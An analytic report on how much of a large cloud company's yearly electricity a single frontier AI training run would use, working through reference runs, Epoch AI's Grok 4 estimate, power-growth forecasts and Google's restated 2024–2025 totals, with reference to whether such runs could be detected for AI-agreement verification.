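# How much of a large cloud company's electricity one frontier AI training run uses

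## Power, energy and how a run is compared with a fleet

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its developer produces it in a training run, a continuous effort that uses many thousands of specialized chips at once to take the model from the start of training to its finished weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned). The largest runs draw from about 100 megawatts to close to a gigawatt of power. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which operate some of the largest data center fleets, each use tens of terawatt-hours of electricity a year. What share of such a company's yearly electricity would one run use, and could someone tell from the published total alone that the run had happened?

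This share matters for AI governance because *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) and later work propose electricity use as an outside sign of large training runs. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten found power monitoring in five of eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Those proposals mostly involve measurements at a site or on a grid. Public figures are much coarser, with one total per company per year that doesn't separate training from inference (answering users' requests). ARI, a US advocacy group, urged Congress in *Information is Power* (2026) to make data centers report electricity use for training and inference separately. Until such a rule exists, outside readers have to start from the company totals.

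### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. Energy is the total it uses over a period of time, so it equals power multiplied by hours. *Measuring electricity*, a primer from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. Data centers need larger units. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. One gigawatt drawn for 1,000 hours is one terawatt-hour (TWh), so one gigawatt drawn for a full year of 8,760 hours is 8.76 TWh.

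Dividing a year's energy use by the 8,760 hours in the year converts it back to average power. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used 43,586,600 megawatt-hours (43.6 TWh) in 2025, according to EY's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* of June 2026. Its fleet therefore drew an average of 4,976 MW, or about 5 GW, the same unit people use for training runs. This average doesn't show how the draw changed during the year. A fleet whose draw climbs steadily from 4 GW in January to 6 GW in December has the same yearly total as one that stays at 5 GW.

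Power and energy are often confused because news about AI data centers usually gives capacity in gigawatts, while companies report their energy use in megawatt-hours. A "one-gigawatt data center" uses 8.76 TWh a year only if it draws its full capacity day and night. Hardware also draws less than its rated power. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, training an image classifier and a language model, drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, compared with the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. An estimate of that server's energy use based on its rating would have been at least a fifth too high.

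Counting only the chips causes an error in the other direction. Ostrovsky writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, that less than half of the power in an AI data center goes to the chips and that cooling takes a good part of the rest. Run power here therefore means all the power used for the run, including its share of cooling and other overhead. Only this figure is comparable with a company total, which is measured at the meter and so includes overhead.

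### The gross share of a run

With both sides in the same unit, the comparison is one division:

gross share = (run power × hours) ÷ fleet electricity of the same year

Fleet electricity is all the electricity the company reports using in a year, across its data centers and other sites. It equals average fleet power times 8,760 hours, so a run's gross share can also be calculated by dividing the run's power by average fleet power and multiplying by the fraction of the year the run lasts. For example, a run that draws a tenth of average fleet power for 90 days, just under a quarter of a year, has a gross share of about 2.5%.

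Three reference runs serve as examples for every company:

- 100 MW for 90 days, which uses 0.216 TWh
- 1 GW for 90 days, which uses 2.16 TWh
- 1 GW for a whole year, which uses 8.76 TWh

These are round numbers, and the last is deliberately high. According to Ostrovsky, the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. At that pace, a tenfold rise from 100 MW to 1 GW takes only a little over three years.

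A yearly electricity total includes the energy a run used but doesn't show how much power it drew or for how long. A run at 1 GW for nine days uses the same 0.216 TWh as one at 100 MW for 90 days, but it puts ten times the load on the local grid. A run can also span two calendar years. If a 90-day run at 1 GW begins on December 1, it uses 0.74 TWh in the first year and 1.42 TWh in the second, so neither year's report includes the full 2.16 TWh.

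The definition of a training run excludes the experiments that come before it. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs account for less than 25% of spending on research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. So a small gross share for one run does not mean that AI development as a whole uses a small share of a company's electricity.

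### Added electricity

Gross share compares a run's electricity use with the fleet's. It does not measure how much less electricity the company would have used without the run, because the chips would probably have been doing something else. That difference is the added electricity, the run's use minus what the same chips would have used otherwise.

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on chips that draw 1 GW, and that without the run the same chips would have served users at 70% of that power. The run uses 2.16 TWh. Serving users would have taken 1.51 TWh, so the run adds 0.65 TWh, or 30% of its own electricity. The run's gross share of the company's electricity still counts the full 2.16 TWh. If the chips would otherwise have drawn the same power on another job, the run would have added nothing. If the company bought the chips for this run and would not have switched them on without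 it, the run adds all 2.16 TWh.

Which of these cases applies depends on the company's plans, which cannot be determined from a yearly total. An outside reader who knows the run's size can therefore calculate the gross share with some confidence, but can only estimate the added electricity as a range. The added electricity, however, is the amount by which the run changes the company's total.

### What a company's yearly total covers

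The totals come from companies' yearly sustainability reports, which cover greenhouse-gas emissions, energy, water and similar matters, and from the data tables that go with them. The reports include electricity largely because a company can't calculate the emissions from the power it buys (known as scope 2) without knowing how much it bought. Whether a company must publish a report or have it checked depends on the jurisdiction.

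The company also has to decide which sites to count, and large cloud companies usually count those under their operational control. According to the *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* from the GHG Protocol, whose accounting rules Alphabet follows, a company controls an operation if it has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies" there. The company then counts all of that operation's emissions, and the electricity behind them, whether it owns or leases the site. It leaves out any site that it partly owns but does not operate. A customer's training run in a cloud company's own data center is therefore normally included in the cloud company's total, whoever owns the model.

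Electricity at leased sites is harder to assign. By default, the tenant counts it in scope 2 and the landlord puts the emissions in scope 3, which covers indirect emissions elsewhere in a company's chain of suppliers and customers. But the GHG Protocol lets either party argue the opposite if it discloses and justifies the choice, so a tenant and landlord that read the same lease differently could both count the site's electricity as their own, or both leave it out. According to EY's report, where Google rents space in someone else's data center, Alphabet puts the emissions from its computing equipment's electricity in scope 2 and those from cooling and lighting in scope 3. A figure that seems to include all the power for a training run in such a building could therefore leave some of it out.

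It is also hard for outsiders to check that the list of sites is complete. WBCSD, a business association that publishes the accounting standard with the World Resources Institute, acknowledged in the 2004 edition that companies might find completeness hard to demonstrate under operational control, since no list of financial assets is likely to match the sites they count. The rule itself may also change. In the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), the organization noted complaints that the definition's key terms are ambiguous and drafted a replacement based on "power or practical ability" to direct an operation. The same draft would recommend financial control, which follows the company's financial accounts, as the main basis and keep operational control as an option. Under the GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026), these changes will become part of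 a single standard, which the organization expects to publish jointly with the international standards body ISO. A company that switches rules could report higher or lower electricity use even if its actual use had not changed.

Accountants check many of these figures, usually to the level of "limited assurance". The *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) from the IAASB, the international standard-setter for auditing, compares this level to a review of financial accounts and the higher level, "reasonable assurance", to an audit. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence for the accountant to give an opinion that the information follows the rules in all material respects. Limited assurance involves fewer checks and gives substantially less certainty, and the accountant states only whether anything came up that suggests a material error. For Alphabet's 2025 figures, EY mainly analyzed the data, questioned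 the people responsible and studied how the company collects it, then wrote that it was "not aware of any material modifications that should be made". EY (2026) used the same wording about Amazon's emissions for 2025, and Meta's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025) describes the same kind of review for 2024.

Such a review makes a large error less likely, but it does not give a margin of error for the total. EY notes that different but acceptable ways of measuring can give materially different results, and that Alphabet estimates electricity from floor area where it lacks bills or meter readings. Alphabet rounds its electricity to the nearest 100 megawatt-hours, which is what a 100 MW run uses in an hour. That rounding does not show how accurate the total is, because any uncertainty comes from the estimates and the reporting boundary.

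### Three comparisons

We can compare a run's electricity use with a company's total for the year, with the growth in that total since the year before, and with the error in outsiders' estimates. For example, a hypothetical company's fleet used 32 TWh last year and 40 TWh this year, an increase of 8 TWh.

| Reference run | Share of the 40 TWh total | Size beside the 8 TWh of growth |
|---|---|---|
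| 100 MW for 90 days | 0.54% | 2.7% |
| 1 GW for 90 days | 5.4% | 27% |
| 1 GW for a year | 21.9% | 110% |

A run's gross share is its electricity as a percentage of the fleet's total, and it shows the run's scale. The run is also compared with the fleet's growth because these fleets expand quickly. A share of growth above 100%, as for the year-long run, means that the rest of the fleet would have had to use less electricity if all the run's electricity were new. Often not all of it is new. For example, a company that trains one model at 1 GW for 90 days in each of two consecutive years has a gross share of several percent in both years, but the two runs contribute nothing to the growth between them.

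One of the two kinds of error is reporting error, the uncertainty in the published total from estimates, changed boundaries, rounding and later corrections. No company in this group is known to publish a figure for it, but tolerances for emissions and water data suggest what people in the field accept. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets rules for corporate climate targets, requires companies to recalculate their starting year's emissions when a change reaches a threshold of at most 5%, according to the GHG Protocol. Apex, which checked a method for calculating water use at Amazon's cloud business, used a margin of 5% either way for errors in the data it sampled. Neither tolerance applies to electricity totals or measures actual error. Still, 5% of the invented company's 40 TWh is 2 TWh, nearly as much as a 1 GW run uses in 90 days. The GHG Protocol's draft would allow companies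 to leave out sources worth up to 1% of scope 2 emissions. If those sources had average emissions per unit of electricity, they could account for up to 0.4 TWh, almost twice what the 100 MW run uses.

Reporting errors are a larger share of the growth in electricity use than of the total. If each year's figure is accurate to within 2%, the error is up to 0.8 TWh this year and 0.64 TWh last year. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(0.8² + 0.64²), or about 1.0 TWh, which is 13% of the 8 TWh growth. An error that the company repeats every year largely cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, but a change in what it counts between the two years stays in the difference.

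Forecast error is the gap between a year's reported total and the total expected from earlier years. It can be large even when every meter is right, because outsiders don't know how many data centers a company will open or how heavily it will use them. Suppose forecasts for the invented company have typically missed by 2 TWh. The 100 MW run would be far too small to notice, even if all the electricity it used was added to the company's total. The 90-day run at 1 GW uses 2.16 TWh, about the size of a typical miss. If its chips would otherwise have served users at 70% power, it adds only 0.65 TWh, which is smaller than the reporting error as well. Only the year-long run exceeds both errors, and on the same 70% assumption it adds 2.6 TWh, not far above the typical miss. A new data center that serves users could cause an excess of the same size.

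## Grok 4 and the electricity one training run uses

The most detailed public estimate for a real training run is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 310 gigawatt-hours (0.31 TWh) of electricity. That is 1.4 times the smallest reference run (100 MW for 90 days) and about a seventh of a 1 GW run of the same length. xAI trained the model at Colossus, its own data center in Memphis, Tennessee, so the electricity totals for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta don't include it.

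### From chip-hours to gigawatt-hours

Epoch AI had no meter reading for the run, so it started from chip time, measured in H100-hours. One H100-hour is an hour's use of one Nvidia H100, the chip that filled Colossus when it opened. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about the training of Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up for Grok 4. It then used four more factors to convert that figure into electricity.

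| Step | Factor | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power of one chip | 700 W | 172 GWh |
| Other computing equipment, such as network switches | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and power conversion | × 1.2 | 419 GWh |
| Average draw as a share of peak draw | × about 0.75 | 315 GWh |

The factor of 1.2 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. The last factor, about 0.75, accounts for chips spending much of their time below peak power during training. Using exactly 0.75 gives 315 GWh, slightly above the published 310. Dividing 310 GWh by 246 million H100-hours gives 1.26 kilowatts per chip, nearly twice the chip's maximum, even after the adjustment for average draw.

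The overhead factors agree with other Epoch AI figures. Together they imply that the chips take 41% of a site's power, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives about 40% for AI data centers generally. Epoch AI also estimates that in September 2024, when Colossus held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, its computing equipment could draw 139 MW. That is 1.39 kW per chip before cooling, compared with 1.42 kW in the Grok 4 calculation.

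### How long the run lasted, and how wrong the estimate could be

The same 310 GWh could come from a small cluster over four months or a larger one over two.

| Average run power | Days needed for 310 GWh | Chips at 1.26 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 129 | 79,000 |
| 150 MW | 86 | 119,000 |
| 200 MW | 65 | 159,000 |

Colossus grew while xAI was developing the model. Epoch AI estimates that it had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. Training would have taken 102 days at 126 MW with the smaller number of chips, or 51 days at 252 MW with the larger. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the US energy research organization EPRI, notes that it is unclear how many chips were online for Grok 4. This hardly matters for a yearly total, because both cases use about the same amount of energy.

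Other disclosed or reported runs suggest that 90 days is a reasonable length for the reference runs. According to EPRI, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model for 90 days, and xAI may have trained Grok 3 for about 120 days. The longest disclosed run among recent large models, for Falcon-180B, took 180 days, so a year-long run would be about twice as long as the longest of these. EPRI also cites an argument that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would surpass it by the time it finished.

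Other assumptions about power use would keep the estimate fairly close to 310 GWh. EPRI gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centers, which would put the total between 284 and 336 GWh. It also gives a peak of about 1,500 W per H100, consistent with 150 MW for the first 100,000 chips at Colossus. If average power were still three-quarters of peak, the total would be 277 GWh. A PUE of 1.4, Epoch AI's default for the peak at sites outside the biggest cloud companies, would give about 360 GWh.

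The number of chip-hours is much less certain. Epoch AI bases its estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague", and warns of significant uncertainty without giving a range. If the true number were 50% higher than the estimate, the run would have used 465 GWh.

Epoch AI's separate estimate that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations provides a rough check on the chip-hours. Spread over 246 million H100-hours, that is 565 trillion operations per second per chip, or 57% of the H100's rated speed of about 990 trillion for 16-bit numbers, the format most developers were then using. EPRI reports that training runs typically achieve only 30–40% of rated speed. At that efficiency, the same operations would have taken 350 to 470 million H100-hours and used between 440 and 590 GWh. The original figures would be consistent with typical efficiency if xAI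 did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The estimate may therefore well be right, but 500 GWh is hard to rule out, which would still be less than a quarter of what a 1 GW run uses in 90 days.

### Run power in late 2026

As of September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists it as the largest known training run by computing used. Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, charts the highest power in Epoch AI's model database month by month, and his August 2026 figure for the largest run was still "over one hundred megawatts". The chart rises only when someone estimates the power of a new model, and Poleg notes that such estimates are sparse. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has little data on closed frontier models since early 2025. Larger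 runs have probably taken place since Grok 4, but outsiders lack the data to estimate their size.

Data centers are easier to measure from outside, because satellites can photograph cooling equipment and local authorities publish permits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November:

| Site | Main users | Power capacity of computing equipment |
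|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW |

About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the capacity at New Carlisle could plausibly be from 740 to 1,450 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the largest in computing power, though New Carlisle can draw more electricity. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), Musk wrote on November 29 that a new grid connection would add almost 1 GW at Colossus 2, but the utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had not confirmed an amount or a date.

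A one-gigawatt site is not evidence of a one-gigawatt run. The figures in the table show the most the equipment can draw, and they leave out cooling, which run power includes. If one run used all of New Carlisle, the site could draw 1,244 MW with a PUE of 1.2, and at three-quarters of that the run would average about 930 MW. But a site can also host many jobs at once, and three companies share Colossus 2. EPRI adds that companies may build a site larger than any planned run needs, so that they have the option of a larger run later.

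A developer could also run one training job on more power than its largest site can supply by linking several sites. Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, according to EPRI, and has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart for training. Distance makes training somewhat less efficient, because the chips have to exchange updates to a shared set of weights throughout the run.

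The power capacity of all a developer's data centers limits how much one training run can draw. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had a total capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. No OpenAI run in those data centers could have drawn more than 1.9 GW at that date, and the practical limit was much lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. If one run had used the entire research and development half, it would have averaged about 0.7 GW at three-quarters of capacity. A run at a single site would have drawn less, because the largest site that Epoch AI lists OpenAI as using at the end of 2025 had 321 MW of computing equipment, enough for a run averaging about 290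 MW including cooling.

Anthropic's fleet was smaller, at an estimated 1.4 GW according to an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor. A gigawatt run at either company was therefore very unlikely in 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. Half of that would more than power a gigawatt run, and the largest single sites are now close to the necessary size. A gigawatt run has become feasible, but neither Epoch AI's list nor Poleg's chart contains one.

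### The growth rate and the forecast for 2030

The EPRI paper gives the usual figure for growth in the power used by training runs, 2.2 times a year since 2018. The figure is for the peak power of the data center equipment behind a run, including cooling. To estimate this growth, Epoch AI fitted a line through models that ranked among the five largest by training computation and had enough published information for a power estimate. It then raised the line to follow the biggest runs more closely than the average of the five. The line is at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, well below Grok 3's 150 MW.

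Growth in power is slower than growth in computation, because chips become more efficient and developers train for longer. Epoch AI relates the three this way:

growth in run power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in hardware efficiency)

Historically, computation has grown about 4 times a year, run length 1.26 times and hardware efficiency 1.4 times. Together these rates imply that power grows 2.27 times a year, close to the rate from the fitted line. For its forecast, Epoch AI assumed that computation would keep growing about 4.2 times a year (range 3.6 to 4.9) and that hardware efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year. It assumed that run length would grow by only 10–20% a year, because many runs already take around 100 days and developers are under pressure to release new models quickly. If runs can't get much longer, the extra computation has to come from larger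 clusters, which draw more power.

Repeated random draws of the three rates from these ranges gave a median growth of 2.6 times a year, with 80% of the results between 2.2 and 2.9. Starting from 80 MW, five years of growth at 2.2 and 2.9 times a year gives about 4 GW and 16 GW, the published range for the largest runs in 2030.

The formula's weak point is that it treats the three rates as independent. A developer that can't train for longer might accept slower growth in computation instead of paying for a bigger cluster, and then power would grow more slowly too. The forecast also leaves out limits on building power plants and transmission lines, so EPRI considers the upper part of the range less likely. Epoch AI says the main uncertainty is the cost of ever-larger training runs, especially after 2030.

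The forecast is now almost two years old. Extrapolated to December 2026, it puts the largest run at roughly 370 to 620 MW, and it reaches a gigawatt between spring 2027 and spring 2028. The lack of a known gigawatt run is consistent with the forecast but is only weak evidence for it, since the public data would not show whether the largest run drew 150 MW or 400 MW if its developer published nothing.

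Data on sites allow a better but indirect check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. The first record in its data was 237 MW in August 2024, and the record in June 2026 was 946 MW. Those two points alone give a slightly lower factor of 2.1 a year. Both rates are close to the historical 2.2 for training runs and at the low end of the forecast.

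In the same records, computing power at the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Electricity has grown 2.3 times a year, which implies that computing per watt has improved by about 43% a year, in the middle of the range that Epoch AI assumed. But computing power has grown more slowly than the 4.2 times a year assumed for training computation. For the forecast to hold, developers would have to train for longer, use a larger share of each site, or use several sites at once.

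Plans for the next two years fit the lower part of the forecast better than the upper. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 GW of computing equipment in 2028, the year for which the EPRI paper forecasts runs of 1 to 2 GW. EPRI also reports a much higher prediction from Anthropic, that linked clusters would draw 5 GW for frontier training by 2027. No single site on Epoch AI's list comes near 5 GW, so a run of that size would have to combine several. Ostrovsky expects that runs could reach 10 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, and that these would also have to combine sites, since the largest US power plant generates only about 7 GW.

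### Why the final run is a small part of the computing

A developer has to choose a model's design, the mix of training data and many settings before it commits a large cluster for months. It tests these choices on smaller models because a mistake in the final run wastes far more computing than a failed test. Most of the tests lead nowhere. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to be sure its method is right before it commits to a large run.

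Epoch AI found that final runs take less than a quarter of research computing at three developers. Older breakdowns can seem to contradict this, but their "training" category can cover many models, including ones that a company never releases. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 included $3 billion for training models, $2 billion for serving them and $1 billion for research computing, which makes training look like half the total. In its summary of the EPRI paper, Epoch AI described AI power as split about equally between training, experiments and serving. Epoch AI later found that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments.

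If OpenAI's computing capacity grew at a constant percentage rate during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, it averaged about 1.1 GW. Running at three-quarters of capacity, it would have used about 7.4 TWh that year. Half went to research and development. If final training runs took less than a quarter of that half, as in the earlier estimate, all of OpenAI's final runs in 2025 together used less than about 0.9 TWh. These assumptions are rough, but they suggest that final runs used at most about an eighth of OpenAI's electricity for the year.

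It has also become harder to decide which computing belongs to the final run. Language models are first pretrained on enormous amounts of text. Developers then increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make successful approaches more likely. EPRI quotes OpenAI's finding that reasoning performance keeps improving with more of this training. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said companies were scaling it up rapidly, possibly to millions of chips.

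Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers, which chips also do when serving users. Some of this work can run on different hardware from pretraining and at other sites. A power meter at the pretraining cluster could therefore miss part of the run, and a meter at a site that generates answers would not show whether they were for customers or training.

The end of a run is also unclear, because a developer can release a model and then continue reinforcement learning from the same weights. Suppose pretraining takes 0.20 TWh, reinforcement learning before the first release takes 0.10, and a later update takes 0.05. Training the updated model took 0.35 TWh in total, of which the update used 0.05. Adding the totals for the two models would give 0.65 TWh, nearly twice the electricity the developer actually used. For a comparison with yearly totals, it is safer to count electricity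 in the year the chips used it and to count shared training only once.

### Chip power in training and on other work

How much electricity a training run adds depends on what the chips would otherwise be doing. Power draw during training has been measured. The eight-chip H100 server described earlier drew at most 1.05 kW per chip, including the rest of the server but not the building's cooling, and Epoch AI's three-quarters factor for average draw also comes from power readings. There is less evidence for other uses. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers average around 70% of their rated power, but this doesn't separate training from serving users, and neither EPRI nor Epoch AI gives a measured figure for the same chips when they are serving users or idle.

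If chips would draw about 70% of their rated power on their next-best job, a training run adds very little electricity use. The increase from 70% to 75% accounts for only about 7% of the run's electricity, which would be 0.02 TWh for Grok 4. Small errors in either percentage would change this estimate substantially, and it would be much larger if the chips would otherwise serve users and sit partly idle at night.

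Long idle periods seem unlikely because the hardware is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Electricity accounts for $25 million to $62 million of that at Epoch AI's assumed prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an owner who switched the chips off would still bear most of the cost. EPRI likewise expects companies to move training clusters to other work when a run ends, and to keep their power demand fairly continuous.

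## Google: a total that grew by more than a third in a year

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centers, so the electricity for a Gemini run is part of Google's yearly total. That total was 43.6 TWh in 2025. Data centers used 42.4 TWh of it, about 97%, and offices and other facilities used the rest. The data centers also run Search, YouTube and Google Cloud customers' workloads.

### Google's electricity since 2019

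The figures for 2020 to 2024 below come from Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025), and those for 2025 come from EY. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google used roughly 3.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2019, which implies a 2019 total of about 12.4 TWh.

| Year | Company total (TWh) | Data centers (TWh) | Growth in total (TWh) | Growth in total |
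|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 12.4 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 15.17 | 14.43 | about 2.7 | about 22% |
| 2021 | 18.29 | 17.66 | 3.12 | 20.6% |
| 2022 | 21.78 | 20.81 | 3.49 | 19.1% |
| 2023 | 25.31 | 24.29 | 3.53 | 16.2% |
| 2024, as first published | 32.18 | 30.83 | 6.87 | 27.2% |
| 2025 | 43.59 | 42.42 | 11.41 | 35.4% |

The increase in 2025 was almost as large as Google's entire electricity use in 2019. Joshi (2026), in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, calls the increase the company's biggest ever and attributes it "almost certainly" to generative AI. Google also links its rising demand to AI. Neither Joshi nor Google shows how much of the increase went to training and how much to answering users.

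As Google's total has grown, a run of any fixed size has become a smaller share of it. A 1 GW run lasting 90 days would have been 14% of Google's total in 2020 and 69% of the next year's growth. In 2025 the same run would have been 5% of the total and less than a fifth of that year's growth. But the power used by the largest runs has also grown, by a factor of about 2.2 a year since 2018, while Google's total grew by an average factor of 1.24 a year from 2020 to 2025. If Google's own runs have grown as fast as the largest runs, its largest run uses a growing share of its total.

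### Why accounts of the growth differ

The table's growth rate for 2025, 35.4%, is lower than the rates Google and others published. The most common figure, 37%, comes from Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026), a post by Google's chief sustainability officer. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gives 38.4%, and New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) gives 39% in its headline.

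The rates differ partly because they cover different things. Brandt's 37% is for the company's total electricity demand. The 38.4% is for data centers only, whose use grew faster than the total because offices and other facilities used less electricity than the year before. The 39% is also a data center figure. New Project Media reports in the body of its article that data centers used an additional 11.8 TWh, an increase of "almost 39%", but the headline gives that rate for the company total of 43.6 TWh.

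TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* had already mixed up the two series a year earlier. It compares 27% growth in the company total in 2024 with 17% the year before, but the 17% is the growth in data center electricity, which rose by 16.8% in 2023. The company total grew by 16.2% that year.

The figures first published for 2024 give growth of 35.4% for the company and 37.6% for data centers. Both are below the corresponding published rates, so coverage doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. Google probably restated its 2024 figures, lowering them before it calculated the growth.

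| What the rate covers | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, 2024 as first published | 32.18 | 43.59 | 35.4% |
| Company, 2024 implied by Brandt's rate | about 31.8 | 43.59 | 37% |
| Data centers, 2024 as first published | 30.83 | 42.42 | 37.6% |
| Data centers, 2024 implied by S&P Global's rate | about 30.65 | 42.42 | 38.4% |

Joshi's figure of 31 TWh for 2024 fits this explanation. He seems to drop the decimals, since he gives 43 TWh for 2025, so he would have reported a total of 32.18 TWh as 32, not 31.

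Because Brandt's rate is a whole number, the new company total for 2024 could be anywhere from 31.70 to 31.93 TWh. The restatement removed between 0.25 and 0.48 TWh, or about 1% of the original figure, which is more than a 100 MW run uses in 90 days. Anyone who tried to find such a run by subtracting one year's total from the next would get a different answer depending on which 2024 figure they used.

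Google recalculates past figures when a change in its structure or methods, better data, or an error makes a significant difference. Some corrections come late, such as the one to the 2020 total in Google's report on 2024. That correction was probably only about 0.2%, much smaller than the one for 2024. Google matches all its electricity with renewable purchases, and a table in the report shows identical totals for the two from 2021 to 2024. For 2020, the renewable total is 0.028 TWh lower, probably because it still matches the uncorrected electricity total.

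### The reference runs beside Google's total

With the restated figures, both the company total and the data center total grew by about 11.8 TWh in 2025.

| Reference run | Share of the 43.6 TWh total | Size beside the 11.8 TWh of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW for 90 days | 0.50% | 1.8% |
| 1 GW for 90 days | 5.0% | 18% |
| 1 GW for a year | 20.1% | 74% |

Grok 4's estimated 0.31 TWh would have been 0.7% of Google's total and equal to 2.6% of its growth.

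The 100 MW run would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the fleet's power draw. If Google's draw had grown smoothly through 2025 at 37% a year, it would have risen from about 4.2 GW in January to 5.8 GW in December, adding 100 MW about every 23 days. The extra day in 2024, a leap year, added about 0.09 TWh to Google's total for that year, or 40% of what the run uses.

Google says the average PUE of its own data centers fell from 1.10 to 1.09 in 2024. If the improvement was exactly 0.01 and applied to all its data center electricity, it saved about 0.28 TWh that year, which is also more than the 100 MW run used.

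A 90-day run at 1 GW would use 2.16 TWh, several times more than any of these effects and more than the 2024 restatement. That is still smaller than the uncertainty about how fast Google would grow. Someone who expected the total to grow at the same rate in 2025 as in 2024 would have guessed 2.7 TWh too low. If the run's chips would otherwise have served users at 70% of the power, as assumed earlier, the run would have added only 0.65 TWh, or 5.5% of the 2025 growth.

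This kind of substitution is easy to imagine at Google, which decides both when to train and what else its chips do. It can move chips from other work to a Gemini run, and back when the run ends, without buying or renting anything. An outside customer's run would involve a contract but might use the same amount of electricity.

Of the three runs, only the year-long one would account for most of the year's growth. If all its electricity were new, Google's other electricity use would have grown by only 3 TWh, less than in any year from 2021 to 2024. That would be surprising, since Google was also expanding its AI products. On the 70% assumption, the run adds 2.6 TWh and leaves more than 9 TWh of other growth, which would look ordinary.

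These shares are for 2025, and a run in 2026 will use a share of a larger total. If Google's total grows by another 37%, it will reach about 60 TWh, and a 1 GW run lasting 90 days will use 3.6% of it. Google published its 2025 figures at the end of June 2026, so if it keeps to the same schedule, it will publish the 2026 total in mid-2027.

### How Google arrives at its total

Most of the total presumably comes from bills and meter readings. According to EY, when Alphabet estimates a site's electricity use from its floor area, it multiplies the area by an intensity factor, which is the electricity such a site uses per unit of area.

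EY's letter doesn't give the share of electricity that Alphabet estimates this way. The rule covers data centers as well as offices, but the intensity factors differ "by office type", which suggests that Alphabet uses them mainly for offices. Floor area would be a poor guide to a data center's electricity use, because a hall full of AI chips can use far more than an equally large hall of older servers. Offices and other facilities used 1.17 TWh in 2025. If Alphabet had estimated all of that and been wrong by 20%, the error would be 0.23 TWh, about as much electricity as the 100 MW run, but only 0.5% of the company total.

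The total includes electricity that Google generates at its own sites. Google purchased 43.48 TWh in 2025, which leaves about 0.11 TWh of on-site generation. That amount could increase. S&P Global reports that Google acquired Intersect Power's data center and energy development business in 2026, so it could now build data centers next to their own power plants. Under the current rules, electricity that a training run drew from such a plant would still count in Google's total, even if it never appeared in a utility's sales.

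Leased buildings are a larger problem because the 43.6 TWh appears to exclude their overhead electricity. Alphabet counts the emissions from that electricity in scope 3. EY's letter lists those emissions as 555,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2025, but it doesn't include the amount of electricity used.

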